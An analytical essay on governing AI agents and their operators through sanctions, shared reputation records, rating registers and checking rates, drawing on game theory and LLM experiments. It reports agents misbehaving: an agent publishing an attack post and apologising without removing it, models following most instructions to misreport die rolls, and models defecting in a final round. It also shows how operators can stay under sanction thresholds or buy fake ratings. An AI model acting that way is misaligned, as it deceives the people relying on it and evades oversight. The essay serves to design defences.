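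Evidence becomes less useful once operators know that it brings leniency. Suppose a project asks operators to explain an incident within two days, and 60% of careless operators answer but only 15% of adversarial ones do. A careless operator is then four times as likely to answer as an adversarial one. If adversarial operators learn that answering helps and half of them answer, the ratio falls to 1.2, and an answer barely helps to tell the two groups apart. Repairing the damage remains better evidence because it takes the operator time or money.

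### Counting bad acts

If an institution has no good evidence about a single act, it can count how many bad acts an operator's agents commit. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose careless operators go wrong in 5% of acts and adversarial ones in 20%, and the project looks at the last 40 acts. If e is the error rate, the chance of exactly k bad acts is

C(40, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 acts are bad. Careless operators average two bad acts and adversarial ones eight, but chance makes the two groups overlap. Adding up the probabilities gives the following error rates for different thresholds:

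| Bad acts in 40 that trigger a sanction | Careless operators it wrongly hits | Adversarial operators it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 4.8% | 8% |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 16% |
| 7 or more | 0.3% | 29% |

A threshold of six looks like a reasonable compromise. But the share of sanctioned operators who are careless also depends on how common adversarial operators are. If 50 of 1,000 operators are adversarial and the rest are careless, the rule catches about 42 adversarial operators and 13 careless ones. If only ten are adversarial, it catches about eight of them and 14 careless ones, so most of the operators it sanctions meant no harm. A careless operator should therefore be able to recover from any sanction based only on a count.

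Counting also takes a long time. An adversarial operator in this example needs an average of 30 acts to reach six bad ones. After only ten acts, a threshold of three would wrongly flag 1.2% of careless operators but miss 68% of adversarial ones. If the project knows which agents share an operator, it can pool their acts and reach 40 acts sooner.

The calculation assumes that one bad act doesn't make another more likely, but a single fault could lead an agent to send six broken changes in one night. A project should probably count these as one bad act, unless the operator kept the agent running after a warning.

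An adversarial operator who knows the threshold can easily stay below it. If every eighth act is bad, any 40 consecutive acts contain exactly five bad ones, two and a half times the careless rate, and the operator never faces a sanction. The rule still cuts this operator's bad acts from eight in 40 to five. The rule works less well if the project starts a new count after every 40 acts, because the operator can then put five bad acts at the end of one block and five at the start of the next, making ten in a row.

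A threshold that penalizes operators only at the sixth bad act forgives the first five with certainty, which is far above the safe limit on forgiveness. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to exploit, but honest operators would then not know when they risked a penalty. It is better to impose a small penalty for every bad act and a larger one for the sixth.

### Why one grave act needs a different rule

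The operator can also choose which five bad acts to commit. A simple count gives a careless typo the same weight as a stolen password. In the Matplotlib case, the count would have included a rejected pull request and a couple of blog posts, well short of six.

How much an act reveals about intent depends on how much more often adversarial operators commit it than careless ones do. In the example, an ordinary bad act is four times as likely from an adversarial operator as from a careless one, and about eight good acts offset that evidence. Suppose a grave act, such as hiding a back door in a change, accounts for one in 10,000 acts by careless operators and one in 100 by adversarial ones. If the project initially puts the chance that an operator is adversarial at 5%, one ordinary bad act raises it to 17%, and one grave act raises it to 84%.

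Some grave acts are only weak evidence of intent. An agent that deletes a project's files because it had too many permissions could belong to a careless operator or an adversarial one, and the project has to stop it either way. In the earlier example, a sound submission gained the project 3 hours and serious damage lost it 60. At those values, suspending the agent saves time on average if the chance that its next submission repeats the damage is above about 5%, even if all its other submissions are sound.

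A project can therefore suspend access immediately after a grave act, without blaming anyone while it still knows little about what happened. It can later use evidence of intent to decide how long the suspension lasts and whether the operator may come back.

### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests or irrigation systems. In 1990 she proposed eight principles that the lasting arrangements seemed to share. One is graduated sanctions, which start small and become harsher for serious or repeated offences.

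The first sanction is often too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Ostrom saw it mainly as a source of information. Offenders learn that others have noticed, and everyone else is reassured that rule-breakers get caught. People who made a mistake can correct it without losing their place in the community, while those who persist face higher penalties and may eventually have to leave.

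The main advantage of a graded response is that an institution doesn't have to judge an operator's intent at the start. Suppose a project warns 100 operators, of whom 20 are adversarial. After each warning, 80% of the careless operators fix the problem, but only 20% of the adversarial ones stop. Half of those who offend again after the first warning are adversarial, and 80% of those who offend again after the second are. The project can then impose a harsh penalty with much more confidence than it could at first.

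*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies of Ostrom's principles, and 36 cases had enough information to judge graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities that used them, 13 managed their resource successfully, compared with four of the 16 that didn't. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019), but it doesn't prove that the sanctions caused the success. Communities that are already well organised may find it easier to run such a system.

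The evidence was stronger for monitors who use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. Communities with such monitors succeeded in 27 of 28 cases, compared with two of ten without them. Enforcement also matters more than the written rule. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in India that all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. A software project probably won't gain much from announcing a detailed scale of penalties if it has nobody to apply it.

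Some critics think that sanctions are unnecessary where people have strong social ties. Cox and colleagues cite Frances Cleaver's work on villages in Zimbabwe, where people preferred spending time reaching agreement to imposing penalties. That may also be true among a project's regular contributors, but an unknown agent's operator has no such ties to the project.

A larger difference is that villagers can't easily take on a new identity, whereas an operator who can get a new account after every warning will only receive first warnings.

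### Responsive regulation

Regulators have the same problem with companies, some of which break rules out of ignorance and others on purpose. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A company can comply with the rules or evade them, and the agency can be flexible or insist on the maximum penalty. Both do better in the long run if the company complies and the agency is flexible, and the agency can sustain this with tit-for-tat.

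In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed this into a pyramid of responses. Regulators normally start at the bottom with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines if the company doesn't comply. At the top are sanctions such as taking away its licence. If the company starts to comply, they move back down. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory involves more than escalating penalties, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) warns against counting every form of escalation as a test of it.

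The evidence that tit-for-tat enforcement works is modest. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker measured how companies perceived a regulator's reactions during investigations. They found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory version, based on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Since the regulator seldom used tit-for-tat, the study provides little evidence about how well it would work if applied consistently.

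Escalation may also fail if people consider the rule unfair. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that escalation's success depends on whether regulators can align the law and the community's moral views, including on when someone is guilty. Operators who regard a ban on agents as prejudice, the view expressed in MJ Rathbun's post, might respond to a harsher penalty by evading it. An operator might also accept a penalty for ignoring a warning but resent one for a fault nobody could have foreseen.

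Regulators also know which company they are dealing with and can do it serious harm. A volunteer project can do little more than ban someone, so its pyramid has a weak top. It could still use a short ladder such as this one:

1. Close the submission, state which rule it broke, and accept nothing more until the operator confirms that they have read the rule.
2. Limit the operator to one open submission at a time and require a person to answer questions.
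3. Suspend all the operator's agents until the operator has explained the cause and repaired the damage.
4. Ban the operator and tell other projects why.

A serious act would move an operator directly to step 3, and convincing evidence of intent would move it to step 4. A run of sound work would move the operator back down. Unknown operators should start under the limits in step 2, because otherwise anyone who reached that step could escape it by opening a new account.

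### Whether to excuse carelessness

So far, carelessness has counted as a reason for a milder response. But operators can decide how careful to be, and they have less reason to take care if institutions excuse carelessness.

Suppose checking an agent's work costs the operator $1 per submission and cuts the rate of bad submissions from 5% to 1%. Each check prevents 0.04 bad submissions on average, so the operator has a reason to check only if the penalty for a bad submission is at least $1/0.04, or $25. If the project excuses half of all bad submissions as honest mistakes, the penalty for the rest has to be at least $50. If it excuses everything that isn't deliberate, no penalty gives a careless operator a reason to check.

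The project could instead excuse only operators who took agreed precautions, such as running the tests and reading the change. Operators who check their agents' work would then pay nothing for the remaining 1%. Those who don't would pay for all of their 5%, so a penalty of $20 would be enough. But the project would have to verify the precautions, and an agent can easily claim falsely that a human has read the change.

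A project should demand more care where mistakes do more damage. Suppose a check takes an operator ten minutes and prevents one bad submission every 25 times it is run, on average. If a bad submission wastes an hour of the project's time, each check saves an average of only 2.4 minutes, less than the operator spends on it. If a bad submission wastes 60 hours, each check saves 2.4 hours. A careless operator's small mistakes may therefore be excusable because preventing them takes more time than it saves, but carelessness with publishing rights or private data is not.

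Excusing operators for whatever they didn't know about would be particularly risky, because it rewards them for not looking. An adversarial operator could give an agent provocative instructions, leave it alone and truthfully deny ordering any particular attack. It makes more sense to hold operators responsible for deciding not to supervise. MJ Rathbun's operator would then be responsible for telling the agent not to ask, even if they never saw the post.

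Harsh penalties for carelessness may also lead operators to hide their mistakes or stop disclosing that they use agents. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar problem with companies that broke pollution rules, and offered lower penalties to those that reported themselves. According to Bright Law's *Self-policing regulation*, *Coerced Confessions*, a study of the programme, found that companies reported more of their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement and if they received immunity from prosecution. Leniency for self-reporting seems to work best when violators also face a real chance of getting caught.

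A project could do the same without giving up much deterrence. If it finds only half of all bad submissions itself, it has to charge $50 for each one it finds to keep the average at $25 per bad submission. An operator who discovers a fault in work already submitted then expects to lose $25 by keeping quiet. If the project charges slightly less than $25 for a reported fault, the operator will report it and still have almost as much reason to check the next submission. A project that can't charge money could suspend an operator for two weeks over a fault it finds itself, and for a little under one week over a fault the operator reports.

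## Relying on a good record: shared reputations and lighter checks

Projects can tell each other which operators they have banned and why, and which operators send good work. Each project then has to decide how much of its own checking this information can replace. Relying on a good record can save a lot of time, but the record may be wrong, or the operator may have bought it or built it up in order to misuse it.

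### When a record can replace repeated meetings

An institution can't punish an agent that never returns, but other institutions can if they know how it behaved. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which someone gets help because of how they treated others.

Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, describe a simple model in which players meet in random pairs, never with the same partner twice, and only one player in each pair decides whether to cooperate. A player's score goes up after helping and down after refusing, and some players help only those whose score is high enough. Cooperation can evolve in this model only if p, the probability of knowing another player's score, exceeds c/b, which is the condition Hu and colleagues cite.

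Suppose an agent saves c by behaving badly. The next institution knows about it with probability p and, if it knows, withholds a benefit b, so the agent expects to lose pb. The agent does better by behaving well only if pb is greater than c. If b = 4c, institutions must therefore know an agent's record more than 25% of the time. If there is only a 7/8 chance that the agent will deal with anyone again, the threshold rises to about 29%.

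Suppose three of ten similar projects share a record, and agents choose their next project at random. If an agent misbehaves at a member project, there is a 30% chance that its next project has access to the record, which is just enough to deter misconduct. But nobody records misconduct at the other seven, so agents have a reason to behave well only at the members. If half of all offenders return under a new name, the 30% falls to 15%, and at least half of the projects would have to join for the record to remain a deterrent.

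Mistakes in the record also raise the threshold. If one entry in ten is wrong, institutions mistake some good agents for bad ones and vice versa, which shrinks the gap in how they treat the two by a fifth. They then have to know the record 31% of the time instead of 25%.

The condition applies to whoever the record is about, so an institution can meet it with records of operators even if agents can't carry reputations themselves, as Hu and colleagues argue.

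### Whether refusing a cheat should count against an agent

Some refusals are justified. Suppose a selling agent turns down an order from a buyer known for false refund claims. If the marketplace scores sellers only by completed orders, the refusal lowers the seller's rating. The seller then has a reason to serve everyone, and the dishonest buyer loses nothing. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, describe this as the main weakness of simple scoring. In later models, scoring also could not keep cooperation stable once players made mistakes, according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*.

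Other rules take into account whom the seller refused. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 players under four such rules, with b = 5c and error rates of 1%. Under all four, it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse them. They differ only in how they treat dealings with someone who has a bad reputation:

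| Rule | Refusing the dishonest buyer | Serving the dishonest buyer | Cooperation with a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | Good | Bad | 96% |
| Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Scoring | Bad | Good | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does so badly because anyone who meets a player with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do. Nowak and Sigmund call shunning grossly unfair, but note that it won a computer tournament in which players misperceived each other and played only a few rounds.

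A marketplace could apply the standing rule by leaving justified refusals out of a seller's completion rate. Under the judging rule, it would also lower the rating of anyone who knowingly deals with a cheat. That rule gives the best result in the table, but it requires everyone to agree on who the cheats are.

### When institutions disagree about an agent

If each institution keeps its own record, the kind of dispute that defeats contrition can spread to other institutions. Suppose project A refuses an operator's work because of a mistaken accusation. Project B still considers the operator honest, so it sees A's refusal as unjustified and stops helping A. Projects that share A's opinion of the operator then think badly of B. Schmid and colleagues note that such disagreements can split a community into groups that regard each other as bad, even though everyone uses the same rule.

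In Pires and colleagues' simulations, the judging rule went from producing the most cooperation to the least when players kept private opinions instead of sharing reputations, and almost no cooperation remained. The scoring rule produced only moderate cooperation, but disagreement between players affected it much less. Institutions that share one record can therefore use a stricter rule than institutions that each keep their own.

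Finer scores also help. Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with scores that move one point at a time, for example between −5 and 5. A player counted as good if their score was at least 0. They applied this to eight rules that earlier work had found to sustain full cooperation when everyone has the same accurate information. With private opinions and an error rate of 10%, four of the eight kept cooperation well above 75%.

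Suppose an agent always behaves well, but an observer misreads one act in ten. If the observer labels the agent by its latest act alone, the label is wrong 10% of the time. If the observer instead keeps a score from −5 to 5, the agent is labelled bad less than once in 500,000 observations, because a bad label then requires several more misreadings than correct readings.

The same tolerance lets bad agents do more harm before they lose their good standing. An agent with a score of 5 can commit five bad acts in a row and still count as good. If it alternates between good and bad acts, its score never falls below 4. The institution can prevent this by subtracting more for a bad act than it adds for a good one. If it subtracts four points and adds one, agents can keep their scores up in the long run only if fewer than 20% of their acts look bad.

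### Forgive in the decision, not in the record

An institution can leave some bad acts off an agent's record, or it can record them all and sometimes help an agent with a bad record anyway. Griffiths and Oren compared the two approaches in *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game*, using simulated populations with scores from −5 to 5. When one player helped another, the recipient gained ten times what the giver gave up. Errors in observing other players did more damage than failed attempts to help.

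When players were generous with a fixed probability of 1–5%, generous decisions and leaving bad acts out of the record both raised average payoffs, but generous decisions raised them more. Griffiths and Oren then let each player's willingness to forgive evolve and depend on the other player's score, and generous decisions again worked better. Leaving bad acts out of the record made almost no difference when observers saw only 80% of what happened, possibly because it made the scores less accurate.

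*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021), an earlier study that used only good and bad labels, reached a harsher result. According to Griffiths and Oren, it found that generous assessments reduced cooperation, while a little generosity in decisions could help. Both studies' results therefore support recording bad acts accurately and being forgiving about access. Accurate records also let other institutions decide for themselves how forgiving to be. Correcting false entries is consistent with this approach because it makes the record more accurate.

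### Language models that judge and report

Institutions may use language models to read agents' records or write the entries. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models agreed when the second person had a good reputation, but their answers varied widely when the second person had a bad one. Most approved of helping such a person, but the models disagreed about refusing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to following the judging rule.

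Almost all the models' answers also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and varied more with the situation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may judge differently. An institution that uses a model to rate agents should still tell it which rule to apply and test whether irrelevant details change the ratings.

Written reports may be more useful than scores alone. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language model agents told to pursue their own long-term interest played a donation game in which no pair met twice. Without a way to share information, agents based on six of the eight models never cooperated, and those based on the other two cooperated in 8% and 36% of rounds. When recipients could post public messages about how others had treated them, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on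 the model.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the numbers had no agreed meaning, and several models still did worse than with messages when the meaning was agreed. A shared record for real agents should likewise describe what happened, so that others can judge whether it matters to them. For example, an agent's late delivery of a translation may not matter to a project that reviews code.

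The messages also gave some protection against lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience. But when the agents knew which round was the last, those based on reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate, even when messages were public. An operator who is about to retire an agent may likewise care little about its record.

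### What public registers of agents contain

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation has to run. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other even if they have never dealt with each other. They wanted the level of security to match the stakes, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

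Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined how people used the standard on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May. It has three registers:

| Register | What it records | Use by mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number and owner, and a link to a file describing its services | About 173,000 agents |
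| Reputation | A numerical rating, labels for what it measures, and an optional link to evidence | More than 150,000 ratings |
| Validation | Independent checks of the agent's work | None |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one live service. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are ready to do business.

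The ratings are hard to compare, and an average across them has no clear meaning. Some run from 0 to 5, some run from 0 to 100, and others give revenue in dollars or a yes or no. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales.

There is also little evidence that the reviewers ever used the agents. The 2025 draft let a client rate an agent only after the agent had accepted a task from that client. In the current version, any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings have no proof of payment and no link to a task. Some reviewers may have used free services, but a reader of the register can't tell them from people who invented a rating.

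Ratings also stay on the blockchain where the reviewer posted them. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent with a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores that agents received on different blockchains. An institution that checks only one blockchain could miss a bad record on another.

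"Know Your Agent" schemes, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, aim to establish who is behind an agent and what that person or company has authorised it to do. They can attach a record to an operator who can't easily replace their identity, though they don't show whether the agent does good work. A marketplace could verify operators this way and then collect its own ratings of them.

### Inflated ratings

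Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. Such groups made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since strangers can get money from the same service. But reviewers in the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

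Removing these reviewers' ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. For most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, an institution therefore has little reason to believe any rating in the register.

Fake ratings are also very cheap, typically costing $0.0027 each to post on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single top rating would lift the median agent above 90 out of 100, because most agents have so few ratings. The typical agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the price of a fake rating.

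Additional honest ratings raise the cost of an attack only slightly. If an agent has ten honest ratings that average 70, 20 fake ratings of 100 bring the average to 90 and cost about five cents in total. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or leaving out extreme values, so that one absurd number can't change the result. This would stop some attacks, but in the same example 11 fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100.

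An institution therefore has to control who can post ratings as well as how it combines them. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of a real transaction, limiting the influence of accounts funded by the same source, and making influence more expensive when more is at stake. Proof of payment alone isn't enough, because an operator can pay itself and lose only the transaction fees.

Operators may also be able to buy a good record. Each identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with the identity. An institution should treat an agent with a new owner much like a newcomer, even if its name and rating are the same.

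### Good records built for one large abuse

A record can be completely accurate and still mislead, because an adversarial operator can behave well until it gets a job worth abusing.

Suppose 70 of 100 new operators are careful, 25 are careless and five are adversarial. Careful operators' agents go wrong on 1% of jobs and careless operators' agents on 5%. Adversarial operators match the careful ones until they get a large job. After 40 small jobs, about 53 operators still have a spotless record. Only 6% of these are careless, down from 25%, but the adversarial share has risen slightly, from 5% to 6.3%. Requiring a spotless record on small jobs therefore screens out most careless operators but doesn't help the institution tell adversarial operators from careful ones.

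Requiring more small jobs helps little if an agent can finish a hundred of them overnight. It is usually better to look at the size of past jobs as well as their number. A hundred honest $1 sales are good evidence that an agent will be honest in another $1 sale, but weak evidence that it will be honest in a $1,000 one.

The institution should also compare what an operator could gain by cheating on the next job with the future profit it would lose. If a seller can expect $200 in future profit from a marketplace, a $50 order gives it much less reason to cheat than a $1,000 order, however good its rating.

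### Trust as checking less often

A good record is useful mainly because it lets an institution check less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking less, which separates it from cooperation. For example, a project that accepts an agent's work but tests every line cooperates with the agent without trusting it.

In Perret and colleagues' model, players meet repeatedly, and checking whether the other side cooperated lowers a player's payoff. Tit-for-tat players check every round. A trusting player starts the same way, but after seeing enough cooperation it checks only occasionally and otherwise cooperates. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat and checks every round from then on. The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit this trust, which cooperates until the other player starts checking less and then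 always defects.

In the main version, players can expect 50 rounds. Each check reduces a player's payoff by a quarter of the gain from a round of mutual cooperation. A trusting player checks the first three rounds and then one round in four. Against a partner who always cooperates, a trusting player loses about 3.7 rounds' gains to checks, compared with 12.5 for tit-for-tat.

Successful strategies spread through the simulated populations. In prisoner's dilemmas, adding both the trusting and exploiting strategies still raised cooperation at every checking cost that Perret and colleagues tried. The trusting strategy was the most common at intermediate costs, and permanent defection was the most common at very high costs.

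In prisoner's dilemmas, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of their acts. A trusting player checks less often, so it in effect forgives the mistakes it misses and avoids some of the retaliation that mistakes provoke under tit-for-tat. The trusting strategy became less common at higher error rates, although it was still frequent at 5%.

Players can also check too rarely. Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas fell when trusting players checked only 4% of rounds instead of 25%. In a 50-round game where players check 25% of rounds, an exploiter can defect about four times on average, including the time it gets caught. At 4%, it can defect about 21 times.

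There was more cooperation and less checking in games where players had less to gain from defecting. So an institution may be able to trust agents more in tasks where their operators share its interest in a good result. For example, a company that submits a fix for software it uses every day also suffers if the fix is bad.

### How often to check a trusted agent

The right checking rate depends on what an operator could gain from an abuse and what it could lose. Suppose an abuse gains the operator V if nobody checks. If the institution checks, it stops the abuse and ends the relationship, so the operator loses future business worth F. With a checking rate of m, the operator expects to gain (1 − m)V and lose mF. Abuse doesn't pay if

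m ≥ V/(V + F).

If V = 10 and F = 90, checking 10% of the operator's acts is enough. But if the operator can easily start again under a new name and so lose only 10, the institution has to check 50%. A bond would lower the rate again, because it adds to what the operator loses.

The stake matters as much as the record:

| Gain from an abuse (V) | Checking rate if the operator would lose 90 | Checking rate if it would lose 10 |
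|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 53% | 91% |

If an institution checks a trusted operator at the same rate whatever is at stake, it wastes time on small jobs and checks too few large ones. Suppose an operator with 90 to lose does 90 jobs with a possible gain of 1 and 10 jobs with a possible gain of 100. Checking 10% of all jobs takes ten checks on average and doesn't deter abuse of the large ones. Using the rates in the table takes only about six checks and deters abuse of both small and large jobs.

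The formula assumes that every check finds any abuse in time to stop it. If checks find only 80% of abuses, the required checking rate for V = 10 and F = 90 rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the operator keeps its gain even when caught, the condition becomes m ≥ V/F. With V still at 10, the required rate is then 11% when F is 90, but 100% when F is 10. If V is larger than F, no amount of late checking is enough, and the institution has to check before it hands over anything valuable.

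An institution also needs to check more often when an operator has several jobs open at once. If the operator can abuse ten jobs at the same time, each with V = 10, it can still lose its future business only once. With F = 90, checking 10% of jobs no longer deters it, and the institution needs to check about 20%. The institution could instead limit how many jobs the operator has open. Either way, the operator mustn't know in advance which jobs will be checked.

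Checks also have to catch honest mistakes, which the threat of lost business may not prevent. If a check takes an hour and prevents damage that would take 60 hours to repair, it saves time on average when the chance of that damage is above about 1.7%. An agent whose work goes badly wrong 2% of the time may have a good record by most standards, but a project should still check all of the agent's work that could cause that much damage. If a fault would take only an hour to repair, an hour-long check never saves time, and the project needs only enough checks to deter abuse.

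Lighter checks also make it harder to notice that an agent has changed. Suppose an operator switches to a worse model and the share of bad submissions rises from 1% to 20%. A project that checks every submission finds a bad one after about five. A project that checks 10% of them finds one after about 50, and by then the agent has sent about ten bad ones. Projects should therefore check more often for a while whenever they learn that an agent has a new model, new instructions or a new owner.

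## Testing whether agents and operators respond to the policy

Checks, dues and limits on forgiveness deter misconduct only if the agent or its operator responds to them. The agent could change its behavior while it works, and the operator could rewrite its instructions or supervise it better. The policy's effect also depends on the people who apply it, since they may treat an agent worse than its conduct deserves. In experimental games, language models respond strongly to how others treat them. There is less evidence on how operators respond, and most of it concerns rules that nobody enforced.

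### Language models under different rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) had six language models play four games with each other, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to earn as many points as it could. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. When the models met only once, nearly all of them defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

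Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time:

- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent record. In a longer version, it also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players could let a third party choose for them, following a plan that everyone had seen.
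- **Contracts:** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average earnings | After successful models spread |
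|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences come from how the models played. Reputation may have done worst partly because the models gave little credit for good conduct. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. An agent with a good record would therefore have met more cooperation under a new name. Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation when models could read written reports about each other, which suggests the form of the record matters.

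The result for contracts supports using bonds, which also make an operator's payoff depend on the agent's conduct. But the game recorded every action correctly, whereas an institution can misjudge what an agent did.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about equally often whether δ, the chance of meeting again, was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is compatible with the theory, because all three values were above this game's threshold of 0.5. With reputation, however, the models contradicted the theory by cooperating more when δ was lower and they had less to gain from a good record. A condition such as δb ≥ c is therefore a better guide to what an operator has reason to want than to what a particular model will do.

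In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to partners who treat them well or badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 540 games of 20 rounds against scripted partners. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient towards defection. Extortionate partners often took advantage of cooperation, but cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. Before each game, the model read that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation.

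The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners, so they seldom abused generosity. They cooperated in only 18% of rounds with extortionate partners, who gave little back. The partner's stated reputation made a smaller difference, with 62% cooperation if it was good and 41.5% if it was bad. Agents might also cooperate less with an institution that takes their good work but rarely rewards it.

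The models differed most in the last round. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good. By defecting, GPT-5.2 gained 2 points and its partner lost 3, in a game where steady cooperation brings 100. An institution that is about to stop dealing with an agent should therefore check any outstanding work before saying so.

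### Reacting to a record and learning from a sanction

In both experiments, the models could see the relevant history when they chose, so the results show that they react to a record, but not that a sanction changes them permanently. De Melo and colleagues reset the models before every game, so they retained nothing from any retaliation in the previous one. The results are therefore compatible with Hu and colleagues' claim that agents learn nothing from punishment.

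A policy can work even if the agent learns nothing lasting, as long as it sees the rule and its own record whenever it acts. A project could begin each reply to an agent with a short note such as "Two of your last five changes broke a test. One more will suspend this account for a month." An agent with no memory could then take its past into account just as well as one that remembers everything.

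The agent also needs a reason to consider future consequences. The models in these experiments had instructions to maximise their total points, so future rounds mattered to them. An agent told only to get one change merged may ignore the threat of suspension. For the policy to work, its operator would then have to change its instructions, or at least save the warning in notes that the agent reads each time it starts.

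What an agent writes is weak evidence that it or its operator has responded to the policy. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, adjusted the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to make it more forgiving. In a game where another player had betrayed its trust, the adjusted model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but made less forgiving choices, often sending only a small sum as a cautious first step. The agent MJ Rathbun likewise apologised while its post stayed online. An institution should therefore count what an agent does after a warning and disregard any apology.

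### What people ask their agents to do

An operator can also use an agent to do something they would be reluctant to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave very similar results:

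| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. The dial may exaggerate this, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. When participants in a later experiment wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as most operators do, only about a quarter asked for any cheating. They didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants to, although participants in a similar experiment about taxes asked slightly more cheating of machines.

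The AI models carried out such requests much more often than people did. In the die-roll game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Human assistants followed about 25–40% of such instructions across the two tasks, even though refusing meant losing money. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.

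Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. General reminders about fairness had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. An institution could put similarly specific prohibitions in its submission form, such as "Do not state that a test passed unless you ran it on this version." But a sentence on a website may influence a model less than one from its user, so the institution would have to test whether its prohibitions work.

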